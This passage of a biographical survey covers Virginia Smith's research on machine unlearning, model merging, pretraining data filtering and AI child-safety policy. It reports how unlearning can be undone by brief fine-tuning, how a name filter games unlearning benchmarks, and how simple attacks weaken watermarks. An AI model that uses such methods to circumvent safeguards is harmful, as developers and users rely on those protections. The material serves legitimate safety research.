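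Methods that fit only the test questions can also score well on benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that returned a refusal whenever a question or answer contained the full name of an author the model was meant to forget. It scored between 99.7% and 100%, though the model itself was unchanged. They accept that filters can work well in practice, but a search for names would miss people whom a user describes in other words. Thaker and colleagues recommended defining unlearning to match real uses and developing algorithms that provably meet those definitions.

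### Exact unlearning by merging models

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, proposed an algorithm with such a guarantee. Smith was again the last author. They divided the fine-tuning data into tasks, such as the posts of one user, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the original model on each. If M₀ stands for the original weights and τ_c for the change that task c makes to them, the merged model is

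M₀ + Σ τ_c.

To remove a task, the developer subtracts its τ_c. Suppose three users change one weight by +2, −1 and +4, for a total of +5. Subtracting the third user's change leaves +1, which is what the first two would have produced on their own. The developer does not have to store every user's changes, because repeating a user's training under identical conditions reproduces them.

Merging reduces accuracy because the changes interfere with each other. When Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, each trained on one invented author, the result was no better than the model before fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had addressed this with masks, which switch on only the parts of the merged change that suit a given task. But they calculated each mask from the merged model, so removing one user meant recalculating the masks of all the others.

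SIFT-Masks avoids this by picking a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight before training. Training on a task can then move each weight only in the direction of that weight's sign, or leave it unchanged, and the task's mask marks the weights that changed. In the example above, if the sign is plus, the second user's −1 becomes 0 and that user's mask switches off the merged change at this weight. Each mask depends only on its own user's data, so the other masks stay valid when one user's data is deleted.

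SIFT-Masks kept accuracy on the 200 authors at 99%. On 100 medical papers, each a separate task, its accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 37.4% for plain merging, but on a set of mathematics problems accuracy rose only from 18.8% to 22.6%. Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 models and reported that unlearning took up to 250 times less computation. That figure matches a case where 500 users ask for deletion one after another. Retraining on all remaining users after each request would mean training on one user's data about 125,000 times, while merging requires this 499 times.

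Like personalization in federated learning, the method needs extra storage. The masks for 500 users take up about as much space as 16 copies of the model. The models were small, with 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The developer must also still have the data that a user wants removed. The method works only on fine-tuning data, so it cannot remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where such knowledge usually comes from.

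### From post-hoc methods to safety by design

Smith brought the critical results together in a talk at Berkeley in November 2024, *Getting Lost in Machine Learning Safety Vibes*. Smith gave the talk again at the University of Pennsylvania in April 2025 as *Getting Lost in ML Safety Vibes*. It concerned post-hoc safety methods, which developers add after training a model. In the abstract, Smith argued that these methods give "positive safety 'vibes'" in isolation but are "quite brittle when deployed as part of larger systems". Besides the work on unlearning, Smith reported that simple attacks weaken existing watermarks, hidden signals that identify text as machine-written. Smith instead proposed safety by design, building safeguards into a model during development.

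In October 2025, Smith discussed AI safety for a general audience on *Does Compute*, a podcast that GeekWire Studios makes with Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. The episode page lists the balance between safety, ethics and efficiency as its subject. According to *Teaching Models to Forget Information* (2025), an automated summary of the episode, Smith also discussed fragile unlearning and watermarks, and the need to check training data before releasing a model.

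Other researchers tested several design methods in 2026, though Smith's abstract does not name particular ones. The simplest is to filter unwanted material out of the pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered models to reach a given level of performance on medical text, and filtering worked better on larger models.

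The effects of filtering also appear to survive later fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters that resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text their developers had removed. Martin Jaggi, who had developed CoCoA with Smith, extended the approach with Glarou in *DETER* (2026). They alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent on text about the unwanted subject, again medicine. A model with one billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

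Another approach keeps the data but makes them removable. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each modified layer, every article used the same 500 neurons, plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Any two articles share only one or two of these extra neurons on average. Facts found in a single article tend to be stored in its own selection, because the 500 neurons used by every article receive conflicting updates from the others. Switching off an article's selection removed those facts and left facts from related articles largely intact, much like retraining without the article. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood fine-tuning that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

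These results support Smith's preference for safety by design, at least as a way to keep knowledge out of a model, but the evidence on safe behaviour is more complicated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared models trained only on safe text with models that also received rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. Before any further training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary use, possibly because a model with no knowledge of harmful content has less basis for recognizing and refusing a harmful request. Models that received the extra material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety training during pretraining survives later fine-tuning better than safety training added afterwards, but that it also made models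 less useful in the paper's experiments.

The tamper resistance of filtered models is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes it to how a model represents its weights, not to the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) rates strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem. Pretraining measures also require control over the training process and large amounts of computation, and they cannot be applied to models already in use. Developers can combine them with post-hoc methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that was built with both data filters and later safety training.

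### Child safety

Smith's most specific work on safety policy concerns child sexual abuse material that offenders make with AI. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) wrote *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Smith was the last author of the paper, a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon and Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse. She and her coauthors write that the main US reporting centre received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025.

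They mainly argue that standard safety research relies on access to data and freedom to test, which the law rightly restricts in this area. AI developers generally cannot legally possess or train on this material, though they can compare files with hashes, digital fingerprints of known images. Authorized reporting hotlines can hold the material and give other institutions limited, secure access, but they are not allowed to test whether a model can generate it. US law enforcement agencies are allowed to run such tests but can lack the money or expertise. Researchers therefore cannot use the usual method of prompting a model for harmful output, and they have no standard data set for evaluation. Exposure to the material can also traumatize the people who do the work.

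Kale and colleagues set out 15 open problems, nine in the main text and six in an appendix. The table lists the nine by stage.

| Stage | Open problems in the main text |
|---|---|
| Development | How far partial cleaning of training data helps; how to stop models from combining separate concepts into illegal content; how to make models resist harmful fine-tuning |
| Deployment | How to detect harmful prompts and outputs; how to assess models automatically |
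| Maintenance | How to identify models altered for abuse; how to unlearn reliably; how to protect users' images from manipulation; how to secure AI agents |

The appendix covers further problems, such as robust watermarks, transparency and ways to reduce human exposure to the material. Some of the 15 problems show the limits of safety by design. Removing every illegal image from the training data may not be enough, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. In a harmless demonstration, Kale and colleagues trained models on separate pictures of blond people and people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blond people wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues also return to unlearning, an earlier subject of Smith's, and argue that child safety requires exact methods because approximate ones cannot guarantee that the material no longer affects a model.

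They ask policymakers to let vetted institutions test models under secure conditions, and to fund research and public benchmarks. They want laws that make people liable for intentionally building or distributing models for this purpose, and rules that require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data and to assess risks to children before release. They also think regulators should examine how app stores, search engines and model-hosting sites prevent the spread of abusive tools.

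Kale and colleagues also argue that the legal limits sometimes require new safety methods, so existing ones would not always be enough even if companies applied them more consistently. They agree that many of the technical problems are common to other areas. They argue that policy and technical work have to develop together, in response to those who would rely on education, victim support and criminal law. The paper covers mainly images and US law, and they leave the exact design of its policies to later work.

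## Posts, research group and honours at Carnegie Mellon

Intel (2022) named Smith, then still an assistant professor in the Machine Learning Department, among the winners of an award for early-career faculty. Intel's announcement also lists an affiliation with Electrical and Computer Engineering, which TWIML AI's biography describes as a courtesy appointment.

Smith was promoted to associate professor between then and March 2025, when Carnegie Mellon University's *Women at the Forefront of Technology, Policy and Society*, a feature for Women's History Month, called Smith the Leonardo Associate Professor of Machine Learning. The biography for Smith's April 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania gives the same title, as does *Teaching Models to Forget Information*, the summary of the podcast episode of 6 October 2025. The university had already used the Leonardo name for another post.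 In 2021 Fei Fang was the Leonardo Assistant Professor in its Institute for Software Research, according to WIA Report's *Carnegie Mellon University Scholar Honored by the International Joint Conferences* (2021).

Smith also contributes to CyLab, which brings together cybersecurity researchers from across the university. In the Women's History Month feature, Smith recalled starting the doctorate amid excitement about big data, when the central problem was how to process it all. Now, Smith said, much of the work deals with the fact that "we actually don't have that much data". In Smith's account, developers of language models have used nearly all of the public internet, and the remaining good data are held by people and organizations who worry about privacy and need a reason to share.

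This makes the move from federated learning to language models look smaller than the paper titles suggest, since the data again belong to phone users, hospitals and companies. It explains the later research on merging models well, which lets a developer remove one user's contribution. It explains the child-safety research less well, because that work starts from the opposite problem, that no developer should have the data.

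### Students and co-authors

Tian Li's role in the group is the best documented. *Tian Li*, a profile from UT Austin's Rising Stars program, describes Li as a fifth-year doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon "working with Virginia Smith". Li had degrees in computer science and economics from Peking University, and belonged to the Computer Science Department, not Smith's department. Li was the first author and Smith the last on FedProx, q-FFL and Ditto, the main federated learning methods of those years. In the profile, Li presents them as parts of one project on heterogeneity, and argues that many of the trade-offs it creates also arise outside federated learning. Li has since joined the faculty of the University of Chicago.

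The positions of Smith's other regular co-authors are less clear. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher, but the order of names does not show who supervised whom or whether a junior author was a student or a postdoc.

Shengyuan Hu worked with Smith on both of the group's main subjects. Hu was the second author of Ditto in 2020 and the first author of the benign relearning paper in 2024. Hu and Smith also wrote a paper with Ken Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu for the 2022 NeurIPS conference on how personalization and differential privacy work together, a question Ditto had left open. The paper is about cross-silo federated learning, in which the participants are a few institutions, such as hospitals, instead of millions of phones.

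The formula for Ditto's best λ helps show why the two interact. In the earlier example with ten honest devices, the best λ was 1, giving equal weight to a device's own average and the shared one. Suppose the devices are hospitals, and each protects its patients by adding noise to its own average before anyone uses it. If this noise has the same variance as the measurement noise, the total variance doubles, the best λ rises to 2, and the shared average should get two thirds of the weight. Independent noise from ten hospitals largely cancels out in the shared average, whereas a hospital working alone is left with all of its own noise. Privacy therefore makes cooperation more valuable, as long as the hospitals are not too different.

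*On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (Liu and Smith, 2023) explains how this research led to a first-place entry in the government-backed US/UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenge. Its opening example is pandemic preparation, where patient data from hospitals and health agencies can help track and prevent the spread of disease.

Pratiksha Thaker worked with Smith on unlearning. Thaker was the first author of the position paper on weak benchmarks and of *Guardrail baselines for unlearning in LLMs*, and Yoon and colleagues cite both. Guardrails are safeguards, such as instructions or output filters, that leave a model's weights unchanged. The name filter in the position paper was a guardrail.

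Neil Kale co-authored that position paper and was then first author of the 2026 paper on child sexual abuse material. Kevin Kuo led the work on exact unlearning by merging models.

### Long-term collaborators

Smith's collaborations have usually lasted several papers. Martin Jaggi and Michael I. Jordan co-authored all three main CoCoA papers with Smith, from 2014 to 2018. Jordan was also one of Smith's doctoral advisers. Jaggi, whose field was optimization, and Smith contributed equally to the first paper.

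Ameet Talwalkar links Smith's years at Berkeley with those at Carnegie Mellon. Talwalkar had been a postdoc in the AMPLab and helped to create Spark's machine learning library, so already knew the problems of training across a cluster. Smith and colleagues, with Talwalkar as last author, posted the MOCHA paper on 30 May 2017, the year of Smith's dissertation. Smith and Talwalkar then worked together on FedProx and LEAF, and on *Federated Learning* (2019), a survey they wrote with Tian Li and Anit Kumar Sahu. In it, the four explained how training on remote devices differs from training in a data centre, listed open problems for newcomers to the field, and called for help from a broad set of research communities.

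Wu, also at Carnegie Mellon, specializes in differential privacy. After the study with Liu and Hu, Wu co-authored the relearning paper and both of Thaker's unlearning papers. Unlearning is related to differential privacy, and a researcher used to the formal guarantees of differential privacy has good reason to distrust an unlearning method supported only by a test score.

Rebecca Portnoff, who leads data science at the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, was the second author of the 2026 paper. Smith's link with Thorn predates that paper, as Carnegie Mellon mentioned it in March 2025. The law limits how researchers can study the material, so an outside partner who knows how offenders use the tools matters more here than in Smith's other research.

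### Honours and funding

The table lists the main individual honours since the doctorate.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Innovators Under 35 | MIT Technology Review | Personalized federated learning |
| 2022 | Rising Star Faculty Award | Intel | Early-career research, teaching and widening participation |
| 2023 | AI Researcher of the Year | Samsung | AI research by people under 35 |
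| 2024 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Early-career research |
| By April 2025 | CAREER Award | US National Science Foundation | A plan for research and teaching |

MIT Technology Review receives more than 500 nominations a year for its list of 35 innovators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Faculty, Ph.D. Student Named to MIT Technology Review’s 2021 Innovators* (2021). The Innovators Under 35 profile describes Smith's work as addressing models that do well on average but badly for unusual users, such as voice recognition that fails on an unfamiliar accent. It also says Smith helped create an open-source testing tool, evidently LEAF.

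Intel chose 15 winners from several branches of science and engineering, and hoped the award would lead to long-term collaboration with its technical leaders. In its citation, Intel credited Smith with some of the first studies of heterogeneity in distributed learning and with helping to organize FLOW, a weekly seminar on federated learning for researchers around the world.

Samsung named Smith one of its five researchers of the year at a forum in South Korea on 7 November 2023 (Samsung, 2023). The company explained why it chose Jason Lee of Princeton, another of the five, but gave no specific reason for choosing Smith. Jun-Yan Zhu, another Carnegie Mellon professor, won the prize a year later, when it was worth $30,000 (Lindahl, 2024).

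A Sloan Research Fellowship supports a promising early-career scientist in the United States or Canada for two years, and rewards the researcher's record and potential more than a particular project. Sloan Foundation's *Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship for Virginia Smith in Computer Science* (2024) lists the grant as $75,000 and names no research topic. The foundation selected 126 fellows that year from more than 1,000 nominees, according to Georgia Tech's *Sciences Faculty Awarded Sloan Research Fellowships* (2024). Smith's papers on language model safety only began to appear in 2024, so the fellowship probably rests mostly on earlier work. The Innovators Under 35 and Intel citations are explicitly about federated learning.

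The CAREER Award, by contrast, requires a proposal. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Early Career Awards*, the National Science Foundation gives these grants only to junior faculty without tenure, who must submit a four- to five-year plan for their development as researchers and teachers. The grants are also larger than a Sloan fellowship. Two listed on the Nebraska page, in engineering and chemistry, were worth roughly $500,000 each.

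The year and subject of Smith's CAREER Award are uncertain. The Pennsylvania biography lists the award, but a biography from the DistributedML 2021 workshop, which gives only a selection of honours, does not. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Faculty Receive NSF CAREER Awards* does not include Smith among its 13 recipients for 2023.

Technology companies have also funded Smith's research. The 2021 biography mentions a Facebook Faculty Award and Google Research Awards, and the 2025 one lists faculty awards from Google, Apple and Meta (formerly Facebook). Companies typically give such awards to support a professor's university research. The 2019 survey, *Federated Learning*, acknowledges awards from Google, Amazon Web Services and JP Morgan, as well as public money from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The acknowledgement covers all four authors,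 so some of the awards may not have been Smith's.
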